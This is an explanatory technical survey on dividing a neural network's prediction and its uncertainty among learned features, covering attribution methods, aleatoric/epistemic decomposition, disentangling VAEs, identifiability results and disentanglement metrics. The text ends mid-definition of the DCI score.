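# Separating Learned Features to Explain a Model's Output and Its Uncertainty

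## What does it mean to divide a prediction and its uncertainty among factors?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each label on a list. It computes the output using layers of simple units connected by weights, which are adjusted during training on examples. The activity of those units mixes information about shape, colour, lighting and background, and the output alone doesn't show which information mattered. Disentanglement research aims to separate what a network has learned into parts that match different properties of the data. Attribution methods divide one number that the network produces among the inputs or the internal features. That number is usually a prediction. It can also be a measure of how uncertain the prediction is, though far fewer methods exist for this.

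An example shows why somemight want to explain a model's uncertainty as well as its prediction. In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) gave a photograph of a white wolf to a ResNet50, a standard image network that they had adapted to tell dog breeds apart. The network labelled the wolf a Samoyed, a thick-coated white dog, but with considerable uncertainty. Their method traced the label to what looked like a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, and the uncertainty to what looked like a wolf's head, fur and legs. These names are human interpretations of groups of image patches, and legs appear in both lists. Still, someone who saw only the explanation of the label would not have learned that wolf-like features contributed to the uncertainty.

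Uncertainty also comes in different kinds. A sharp picture of a wolf, an animal that never appeared in training, can get the same uncertainty score as a blurred picture of a familiar dog. An engineer collecting new training data would label and keep the wolf picture but discard the blurred one, since a network can learn little from it.

### Features inside a network

For each input, every unit in a network layer has a number called its activation. The list of these activations is the layer's representation of the input, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A feature is a property that the network represents in that space, as one unit, a direction or a group of directions. (Pixels, words and table columns are input features.) A factor of variation is a property of the data that can change by itself, such as an animal's pose or the lighting. Ordinary training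 pushes a network towards correct outputs but doesn't require each factor to have its own unit.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neuron 1929 in a late layer of ResNet50, which became highly active for both lipstick and wild boars. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the most famous polysemantic neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

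A simple rotation can produce units that respond to more than one feature. Suppose a layer has two units and represents two features, "snow" and "pointed ears", with snow driving only unit 1 and ears driving only unit 2. If the whole arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, snow raises both units, while ears lower unit 1 and raise unit 2. The next layer's weights can undo the rotation, so the output stays exactly the same. The layer still represents both features, but their directions no longer line up with the units. The nonlinear functions that networks apply to each unit favour the unrotated arrangement to some extent but don't guarantee it.

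*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this rotation from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then have to overlap, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others.

Researchers now disagree about how much arbitrary mixing there is. In an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence. On this view, most neurons that look mixed started with one job and expanded into related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". From preliminary audits of one language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job,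 but concedes that the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron they describe activates for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Those inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

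An explanation could be long even if each of its units were readable. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a language model must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An explanation that lists all these neurons therefore gets longer as models grow.

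### Attribution and its bookkeeping

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the standard definition. Take a function F with inputs x₁ to xₙ, and a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of anything interesting, such as a black image. An attribution is a list of scores a₁ to aₙ, in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x) relative to the baseline. They also ask that the scores add up:

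a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Conservation, also called completeness, requires the shares to add up to the total being divided. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) impose this rule at every layer. Their method passes the output backwards through the network as "relevance", keeping the sum of the scores the same in each layer, until it reaches the pixels.

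Scores that add up to a model's output can still be wrong, as Bach and colleagues acknowledge. To put their counterexample in numbers, suppose a classifier adds two terms, +5 from one pixel and −2 from another, for an output of 3. One rule divides the 3 in proportion to the size of each term, ignoring signs, and gives the pixels 2.14 and 0.86. Another rule gives them 5 and −2. Both sets of scores add up to 3, but the first makes the second pixel appear to support a label that it counted against.

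Two defensible rules for dividing a prediction can give different answers, with no obvious way to choose between them. Suppose F returns the smaller of its two inputs, which change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, follows a straight line from the baseline to (1, 3) and adds up how strongly F responds to each input along the way. The first input is always the smaller one on that line, so it gets the whole score of 1 and the second gets 0. The Shapley–Shubik method instead changes the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the resulting changes in F. F changes only when the last input does, so each input gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

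In this definition, F can also be a measure of uncertainty, in which case the result is an uncertainty attribution. Bach and colleagues measure each pixel's contribution from a baseline where the classifier is maximally uncertain, which makes sense for explaining the evidence for a label. But a better baseline for explaining uncertainty would be an input the network is certain about, which a black image may not be.

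### Measuring uncertainty

For a classifier the usual measure is entropy. If the labels have probabilities p₁ to p_K, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

and the unit is the bit. A two-way prediction of (1, 0) has an entropy of 0, (0.9, 0.1) has 0.469 bits and (0.5, 0.5) has 1 bit. With ten dog breeds to choose from, the ceiling is about 3.32 bits. For a numerical prediction, such as a price, the common choice is variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

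A single network outputs probabilities, so its prediction already has an entropy. But *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) notes that deep networks that model their output distribution directly are often overconfident. We also can't tell from one network how much its answer depended on chance during training. Many methods therefore collect several predictions for the same input and measure their spread.

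An ensemble does this by training the same kind of network several times from different random starting weights, so that each run ends with somewhat different weights. The networks tend to agree on inputs like those in the training data, because they all learned to fit that data, and can differ more on other inputs. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) brought the approach to uncertainty estimation and tested it on problems as large as ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs.

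Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, found a way to get varied predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not fit its examples too closely. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network many times. Each pass drops different units and returns a slightly different prediction. The mean of these predictions serves as the answer and their spread as the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani showed that the procedure approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a probability distribution over possible weights instead of the single setting kept by ordinary training. Monte Carlo dropout also requires no change to the training procedure, while ensembles need much more computation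 to train, as *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out. However, it requires repeated passes for every prediction.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A set of predictions holds more information than its average. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018) describe two ways to use this extra information, one for entropy and one for variance.

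With entropy, the order of the steps does the work. Average the members' probabilities and then take the entropy, and the result is the total uncertainty. Take each member's entropy and then average, and the result is the uncertainty that remains even after one settles on a particular set of weights. That is the aleatoric part: noise or ambiguity in the data, which more training data would not remove. What is left over is disagreement between the members. It is the epistemic part, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more data or a better model could remove. With W for the weights, x for the input and y for the label:

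total entropy = mean entropy of the members + disagreement

H[y | x] = E_W[ H[y | x, W] ] + I(y; W)

The last term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much knowing one would reduce uncertainty about the other. It is never negative.

Two members and two labels are enough to see the split at work. All the uncertainties below are in bits.

| Members' predictions | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
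|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50/50 in both rows. In the top row, the two members are each fairly confident but contradict each other, so more training data should help. In the bottom row, both members give even odds. If those odds are right, more examples won't improve the prediction.

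For variance the tool is an identity from probability theory, the law of total variance:

total variance = variance of the members' means + mean of the members' variances

For variance, the epistemic part is the variance of the members' means, and the aleatoric part is the mean of their variances. With the two labels coded as 1 and 0, the members' means in the top row are 0.9 and 0.1, whose variance is 0.16. Each member's own variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the total is 0.25. The bottom row has the same total, all of it aleatoric. Variance and entropy both distinguish the two cases, but they give different proportions. In the top row, disagreement makes up 64% of the variance and 53% of the entropy. Anyone explaining epistemic uncertainty therefore has to say which measure they are using. Bley and colleagues, for instance, explain the variance across an ensemble whose members each output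 a single number, which is the disagreement term alone.

Depeweg and colleagues show that the disagreement about an input, which is the epistemic part of its uncertainty, equals the amount by which learning the input's true label would, on average, reduce uncertainty about the weights. It should therefore pick out the examples most worth labelling. They tested this on a toy curve with 750 data points, many at the edges and in the centre and few in between, and with noise that varied along the curve. The epistemic part rose where data were sparse, but total uncertainty did not pick out those regions. They then used each score to choose new training points over 150 rounds. Choosing by the epistemic part gave a better test log-likelihood (higher is better) than choosing by the total, −1.79 against −1.92, and the difference was larger on a harder two-dimensional simulation, 1.18 against 0.57.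 On a problem where the two scores behaved alike, the results were nearly the same.

These were small problems, and the split depended on how the researchers approximated the distribution over weights. One setting matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow method they treat as the gold standard, but others did not. A more basic limit is that the epistemic term measures only disagreement among models. If every member of an ensemble gives the wolf a 99% chance of being a Samoyed, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Researchers also dispute whether the two parts can be separated cleanly in realistic networks.

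### Two meanings of "disentangle"

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, use "disentangled" to refer to separating features. An ordinary heatmap shows which pixels mattered to a prediction but doesn't separate the reasons they mattered. For one network's "basketball" output, they split the heatmap into four, which they read as the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. Each pixel gets a score for each concept, and under conservation all the scores still sum to the output.

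Depeweg and colleagues describe two types of uncertainty as "entangled" in a single prediction. Separating them does not involve features. It gives two numbers for the whole input and does not show where in the picture either type of uncertainty comes from.

Suppose the wolf photograph is also blurred, and the ensemble splits as in the top row of the table above. An engineer then knows that about half of the one bit is epistemic, but not what in the picture is responsible. Attributing the total to features might give 0.5 to smeared edges and 0.5 to the wolf's head, which leaves open whether new training data would help with either. Attributing each part separately answers both questions. These figures are invented, and they assume a baseline with no uncertainty:

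| Feature | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smeared edges | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Wolf's head | 0.069 | 0.431 | 0.500 |
| Sum | 0.469 | 0.531 | 1.000 |

The engineer can see that more wolves in the training data would reduce most of the epistemic part, and that a steadier camera would reduce more of the rest. Each column adds up because of conservation, and each row adds up if the attribution method is linear, meaning that its scores for a sum of two quantities are the sums of its scores for each. Sundararajan and colleagues list linearity among the properties a method should have. Neither property guarantees that the row labels are meaningful. If one feature responded to both smeared edges and grey fur, its row would combine a camera fault with a gap in the training data, even though every sum in the table would still be correct.

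## Can a network learn to keep separate factors in separate units?

An attribution would be much easier to read if one unit responded only to smeared edges and another only to grey fur. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee such units, so researchers have tried changing the training to produce a disentangled representation. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) uses this term for an internal code in which each unit follows a single factor of variation and barely responds to the others. The definition covers features, not kinds of uncertainty.

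Much of the early work used simple computer-drawn images, because the drawing program's settings are the true factors. The 2D Shapes data set, also called dSprites, has 737,280 small black-and-white images, one for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. A researcher can change one setting and see which units' values change.

### Variational autoencoders and the β-VAE

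Most of these methods modify the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced. A VAE has two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. Each training step works like this:

1. The encoder reads an image x and outputs two numbers for each unit of the code, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
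2. The model draws a value for each unit, z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). As *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains, writing the draw this way keeps the randomness outside the networks, so ordinary gradient-based training still works.
3. The decoder turns the values z into an image.
4. Training adjusts both networks to raise this objective:

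average log p(x | z) − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image, q(z | x), is from a fixed prior p(z) in which every unit is an independent standard Gaussian. Such a prior is called factorised because the probability of a whole code is the product of the probabilities of its units.

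For one unit the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A unit that ignores the image can output μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, which makes the divergence zero. A unit that places an image precisely, at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, has a divergence of about 3.8. Storing information about the image therefore lowers the objective unless the reconstruction improves enough to offset the added divergence.

The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2016, multiplies the divergence by a number β, usually greater than 1:

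average log p(x | z) − β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

A larger β pushes the code harder towards independent units but makes the reconstructions worse. Kim and Mnih explain this by splitting the divergence, averaged over the data set, into two parts. The first is the mutual information between image and code, or how much the code reveals about the image. The second is the distance between the prior and the codes of all the images pooled together. Only the penalty on the second part encourages independence, but β penalises both. If β is too high, the code no longer contains enough information to recover the factors.

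### Penalising only the dependence

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, split the divergence further, into three parts:

mutual information + total correlation + distance of each single unit from its prior

Total correlation measures how far the units are from being independent, and is zero only when they are fully independent. For example, if two units are each 0 half the time and 1 the other half, and they always match, their total correlation is 1 bit.

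Chen and colleagues' method, β-TCVAE, applies the extra weight β to the total correlation alone. Kim and Mnih independently arrived at an equivalent objective, FactorVAE, which keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation. Computing the total correlation exactly would take a pass through the whole data set at every step, so both methods estimate it. β-TCVAE uses a formula on each small batch of images. FactorVAE shuffles each unit's values among the images in a batch, which destroys any dependence between units, and trains an extra network to tell the shuffled codes from real ones, which is easier when the units are more dependent.

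Both methods improved the trade-off. On 2D Shapes, Kim and Mnih's best FactorVAE setting averaged about 0.82 on their disentanglement score, against about 0.73 for the best β-VAE, with a reconstruction error of around 45 for each. On a data set of simple 3D scenes, the top scores were similar, but FactorVAE's reconstruction error was slightly lower, at 3515 against 3570. Chen and colleagues removed the mutual-information penalty and saw no significant difference, which suggests that the penalty on total correlation was responsible for the improvement.

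Low total correlation isn't enough. Kim and Mnih point out that if all but one of the units didn't depend on the image, the total correlation would be zero but the code would be nearly useless. Both FactorVAE and β-VAE also had trouble with shape on the 2D images, partly because shape is one of three distinct types and their units are continuous.

The rule that a higher β gives better separation has exceptions. Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025), in *L-VAE*, trained β-VAEs on four data sets with many learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths. On MPI3D, a set of robot-arm images, values of β below 1 tended to improve both disentanglement scores and reconstructions. They therefore let the model learn the weight during training.

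### Why unlabelled data cannot choose the code

Independence is a weak test, because many different codes can pass it. Take two true factors a and b, say size and horizontal position, and suppose that they are independent standard Gaussians. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

r₁ = (a + b)/√2

r₂ = (a − b)/√2

Each new variable has variance ½(1 + 1) = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. Since they are jointly Gaussian, r₁ and r₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. Changing either size or position now changes both units, but a decoder that first undoes the rotation will produce the same images with the same probabilities as before. The images alone therefore give no evidence for one code over the other.

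Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that this problem is general. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many codes have the same distribution as the true factors but mix all of them in every unit. The factors needn't be Gaussian, because the proof stretches each one until it is Gaussian, rotates the result, and reverses the stretching. Specialists in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover separate sources from mixed signals, had known since 1999 that the nonlinear version of their problem had no unique solution.

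The theorem rules out a guarantee of finding the right code, but a method can still find it if its design happens to favour that code. Such built-in preferences are called inductive biases. Locatello and colleagues tested how dependable the leading methods' biases were. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods (including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE), six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven data sets. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

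The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A bad setting with a good seed often beat a good setting with a bad seed. No measure that works without labels, such as reconstruction error, reliably identified the good runs. Good settings didn't transfer well either. A setting chosen for its score on one data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same data set and score, with a new seed. That fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, close to chance, when the score was different too.

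The penalties act on the sampled values z, and the study found that these became less dependent on one another as the penalty grew. But researchers usually take the means μ as the representation, and for most methods the means became more dependent. All of these results come from toy-like data and penalty strengths fixed in advance. A particular method could have done better with more tuning, but tuning requires labels, which unsupervised methods are supposed to do without.

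### What restores identifiability

Identifiability means that the data and stated assumptions determine the true factors, except for harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. Each remedy below adds something that can distinguish a and b from r₁ and r₂.

**Time order or another auxiliary variable.** Suppose the images come from a video, and halfway through it the variance of a rises from 1 to 4 while that of b stays at 1. The covariance of r₁ and r₂ is half the difference between the two variances, so it rises from 0 to 1.5. The true factors are still independent at every moment, but the rotated ones are correlated after the change, so we can tell which pair is the true one.

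*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) turned this idea into a general method. A network is trained to tell real pairs of an observation and its auxiliary variable from pairs in which the auxiliary variable has been shuffled. The auxiliary variable can be a time stamp, the recent past, a class label or an accompanying sound. The network must compute one feature per source and add up their separate contributions. With unlimited data, those features recover the sources, up to order and a rescaling of each.

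The guarantee assumes that the sources are independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and that a smooth, invertible function turns them into the observations. The auxiliary variable must also change the sources' distributions in enough different ways, which is the hardest condition to meet. For n sources, the variable needs at least 2n + 1 suitable values, or five for two sources. Gaussian sources that change only in mean and variance are too simple for the theorem to cover, even though such a change exposes the 45-degree rotation in the video example.

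If two images differ only in size, the correct code changes in one unit and the rotated code changes in two. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proved that pairs of images that share some factors can identify the factors, even if nobody records which ones changed. The theorem assumes independent, continuous factors and a smooth, invertible process that generates the images. The number of changed factors must be known and constant, and which factors are shared must vary enough between pairs to single out each one.

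In practice, the method estimates how many factors the two images share. It encodes both images, measures how much each unit's distribution differs between them, and sets a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest difference. It treats units below the threshold as shared and averages them, so that both images must have the same value there. Across five data sets, including photographs of a real robot arm, models trained this way clearly outperformed unsupervised ones. The researchers could also use reconstruction error to pick good models without labels. The method worked best when few factors changed. An older method got worse when it was given only one changed factor in pairs where others had changed too.

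Other kinds of pairing give different guarantees. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out what one can conclude from labels for some factors, pairs known to match on a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor.

Labels showing the sizes of some images would favour a over r₁. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) found that very few labels were enough to pick good models from a batch trained without supervision, and that using the labels during training worked better. Imprecise labels, and labels for only some of the factors, also helped. This approach assumes that someone already knows which factors are important.

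Correlated factors are still hard to separate when they are labelled. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, proved that forcing units to be independent can weaken their match to the labelled properties. Suppose two properties have a correlation of 0.6 and a network's code contains both exactly. With no constraint, each unit can have a correlation of 1 with its own property. If the units must be uncorrelated with each other, their formulas give at most 0.95. If each unit must instead be uncorrelated with the other unit's property, the limit is 0.80. Their solutions are simple matrix operations, which they also apply to already trained networks, such as the image models CLIP and DINOv2.

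**Interventions.** If an experimenter holds factor a fixed, one unit of the correct code stops changing, but both units of the rotated code keep changing because both depend on b. This works even when the factors are dependent, including when one causes another. Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang proved in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) that perfect interventions, which set a factor to a chosen value regardless of the others, identify the factors up to order and scale. Imperfect interventions can leave small groups of factors mixed together.

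These proofs also restrict how the factors produce the data. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) notes that the basic result of Ahuja and colleagues assumes a polynomial function from factors to data. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) drops that restriction but requires two perfect interventions on every factor, which is hard to achieve in most experiments.

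**Restrictions on how factors generate data.** The last option adds no information beyond the images and assumes more about where they came from. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that each factor changes the image in its own direction. If f turns factors into an image, then a small change in one factor must alter the pixels in a direction at right angles to the change from any other factor:

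(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j

For independent factors, they prove that this identifies the code if at most one factor is Gaussian. The two-factor example shows why this condition is needed. If a and b change the image in perpendicular directions and by equal amounts, r₁ and r₂ also change it in perpendicular directions. The rotation then can't be detected by checking for perpendicularity, and if both factors are Gaussian, it can't be detected from their statistics either.

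Simon and colleagues extend the result to dependent factors, provided that every combination of factor values is possible. In their example, a ball's position on a rectangular field can be described either by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by distance and angle from the centre. The longest distances occur only towards the corners, so some combinations of distance and angle are impossible, and only the horizontal and vertical coordinates meet the condition. In their experiments, invertible networks trained with a penalty for breaking the right-angle rule reliably recovered the true factors.

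This is compatible with the impossibility result, although they present it as a challenge. Locatello and colleagues said that unsupervised learning needs an inductive bias, and the right-angle rule is one. The rule may also help explain why VAEs sometimes succeed, since earlier work found that their training implicitly favours perpendicular effects. The weak point is that real factors may not obey the rule. For example, moving a lamp and turning a face can both darken the same cheek.

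### Unseen combinations

One hope was that separated codes would handle new combinations of familiar factors. A model that has seen red triangles and blue squares should also handle a blue triangle if it stores colour and shape separately.

In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues tested this with models that separated the factors very well. They achieved this separation by giving a network two images and an instruction to copy one property, such as shape, from the second to the first. They left whole ranges of combinations out of the training data. For one test, the training images showed squares only on the left and other shapes on both sides.

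The models failed. When shown a square on the right, they typically drew a different shape, such as an ellipse, in the correct position. The encoder contributed to the error along with the decoder, because it put the image in the wrong part of the code, close to combinations it had seen. Tests on 3D shapes gave a similar result, and robot-arm images showed a milder version of the same shift. An earlier study by Montero and colleagues found that models could fill in a single missing combination but not a whole missing range, which helps explain why other researchers had reported success.

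The 2020 study of image pairs by Locatello and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. They trained classifiers to recognise shape, for example, from images that were all one colour, then tested them on other colours. Better-separated codes were associated with higher accuracy. But the encoder had already been trained, without labels, on the full range of combinations, and only the classifier was tested on combinations missing from its training. Separated codes can evidently help a classifier reuse what the encoder has learned. This doesn't show that the encoder will separate the factors correctly in a kind of image it wasn't trained on, where an explanation of the model's uncertainty would be most useful.

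Separation may still be necessary, even if it isn't sufficient. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a model that handles all new combinations of concepts perfectly must represent each input as a sum of separate parts, one per concept. It cites earlier evidence that versions of CLIP with more disentangled representations do better on unusual pairings of objects and attributes.

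### Results outside toy images

In 2025 and 2026, researchers have moved well beyond coloured shapes. *DiffSDA* (2025) separates factors in real-world sequences using a diffusion model, which generates data by turning noise into data step by step, and reports better results than earlier methods. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) swaps parts of the codes of different images, decodes the mixed code, and uses an already trained diffusion model to assess how realistic the resulting image is. A code that splits factors in the wrong places should tend to produce implausible images. Realism alone isn't enough, because a decoder could learn to produce realistic images unrelated to the code.

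Cell biology is one of the more promising areas because experimenters can intervene on individual genes. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (2025) describes a VAE that can predict the effect of changing two genes together when its training data contains each change only separately. The theory behind it assumes that each intervention affects only one hidden factor, so its guarantee would not hold for a gene change that disturbs two cellular processes at once. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) matched the factors its model learned to the genes experimenters altered. One of the links it found between factors, from the genes JUN to SNAI1, agrees with known biology. This is encouraging, but nobody has a complete list of the true factors in a cell to check the rest against.

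In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built a test where the true factors are known. Their "light tunnel" contains a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters, light sensors and a camera. The five factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. A network trained with labels could recover all five from the photographs, so the photographs contain enough information to determine them.

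Gamella and colleagues tried one method from each of three families, based on interventions, several views of the same scene, and sequences over time. None recovered the factors consistently. The intervention method was trained on 60,000 images with interventions on every factor, but its recovered factors had an average correlation of only 0.285 with the true ones, where 1 would be perfect. On simulated images of the same tunnel, without the noise of a real lamp and camera, it reached 0.891. They conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in how the factors produce the images. The multi-view method couldn't separate the two filter angles, even though one of its views included a sensor reading that followed one angle almost perfectly. Noise can't fully explain the failures, because most of the methods also failed on the simulated data.

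Tests like this are rare because real data seldom come with a record of the factors that produced them. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides a large set of realistic simulated images and videos in which every factor and causal link is known.

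## What counts as disentangled, and can it be measured?

Gamella and colleagues knew the true lamp and filter settings of the light tunnel, so they could tell that the methods had failed on it. They also had to choose a score for comparing those settings with what the networks had learned. Researchers use several such scores, which can give conflicting results for the same network because they are based on different definitions of a disentangled representation. Locatello and colleagues compared six scores and found that most agreed on simple 2D shapes, but only mildly on more realistic data. All these definitions and scores concern separating features, not kinds of uncertainty.

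### Competing definitions

The most common definitions require a one-to-one match between units and factors. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) and *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) independently divide this requirement into three properties. Modularity, which Eastwood and Williams call disentanglement, means that each unit captures at most one factor. Compactness, which they call completeness, means that only one unit captures each factor. Explicitness, which they call informativeness, means that the code contains enough information to recover every factor, and some researchers also require that a linear formula can do so. "Disentanglement" can therefore mean either the whole goal or just modularity.

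A code can be modular without being compact. For example, an object turned to 359 degrees looks nearly the same as one turned to 1 degree, even though the numbers are far apart. Eastwood and Williams trained networks on pictures of a teapot at random angles and found that several units varied with the angle, some of them much like its sine and cosine. Ridgeway and Mozer left compactness out when they evaluated their own method.

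For attribution, it seems reasonable not to require that each factor be encoded in a single unit. If two units encode an angle's sine and cosine, and the scores obey conservation, one can add the two units' scores to get the angle's share of an output. But if a unit mixes angle with colour, one can't tell from its score how much each contributed.

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement in terms of changes in the world instead of individual units. Its example is a small grid with one object, which can move horizontally or vertically and change colour. An object that leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge, and the colours also run in a circle. These changes form a group, meaning that any two in a row amount to another change in the set, and every change has one that undoes it. The group splits into three subgroups: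 horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it divides into parts and each subgroup affects only its own part.

A part can contain several units. For example, Higgins and colleagues describe a code for the grid with six numbers, two for each subgroup. Each pair marks a point on a circle, and one step in the world rotates one pair by a fixed angle. Rotation is linear, so they call this a linear disentangled representation. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) later proposed a measure of how close a network comes to it.

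This definition rules out some separations that seem natural, such as separate units for an object's rotation about each of three axes. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. The group of 3D rotations therefore doesn't split into one independent subgroup per axis, and all three rotations have to share one part of the code.

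Whether a code counts as disentangled also depends on how a researcher splits the symmetry group into subgroups. Suppose a code for the grid has one unit for colour and two for position, which store x + y and x − y. This code is disentangled if one subgroup covers all movement, but not if horizontal and vertical moves are separate subgroups. Higgins and colleagues accept this because different tasks call for different levels of detail. They leave open how to find a useful split, but suggest that an agent could discover one by acting in the world. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that such interaction is necessary.

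Identifiability theory supplies another kind of definition: a method succeeds if it recovers the true factors up to a stated class of changes, called an equivalence class. If the true factors are size a and horizontal position b, the usual classes are:

| Changes allowed | A code that qualifies | Does each unit follow one factor? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | (3b, −2a) | Yes |
| Reordering and a separate invertible function for each unit | (b³, −2a) | Yes |
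| Any invertible linear mix | (a + b, a − b) | Not necessarily |

Apart from scale, the code in the bottom row is the rotated pair r₁ and r₂, which can't be distinguished from the true factors using unlabelled data. It passes one definition of disentanglement because a linear formula recovers both factors from it perfectly, but it fails another because neither unit is modular. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) points out that an evenly mixed code like this gets the lowest possible disentanglement score. A theorem can therefore guarantee recovery up to a linear mix even if no unit in the resulting code represents just one factor.

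Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) compared the competing definitions in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, using category theory, a general mathematics of structures and the maps between them. They propose that the core of disentanglement is a product, a whole built from separate components. They hope the comparison will help researchers choose a definition that suits their problem, and they don't name one as the best.

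### Four common scores

The usual disentanglement scores compare the learned units c₁ to c_m of a code with the true factors z₁ to z_d on a set of examples.

**DCI**, named after Eastwood and Williams's three properties, uses a probe, which is a separate model trained to predict each factor from the code. The probe has to reveal how important each unit was for each prediction. If R_ij is the importance of unit i for factor j, the disentanglement score turns each unit's importances into proportions and takes their entropy:

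P_ij = R_ij / (R_i1 + … + R_id)

D_i = 1 + (P_i1 log_d P_i1 + … + P_id log_d P_id)

D = ρ₁D₁ + … + ρ_mD_m

Here ρ_i is unit i's share of the total importance. The logarithm has base d, so a unit that matters equally for every factor scores 0 and a unit that matters for only one factor scores 1.

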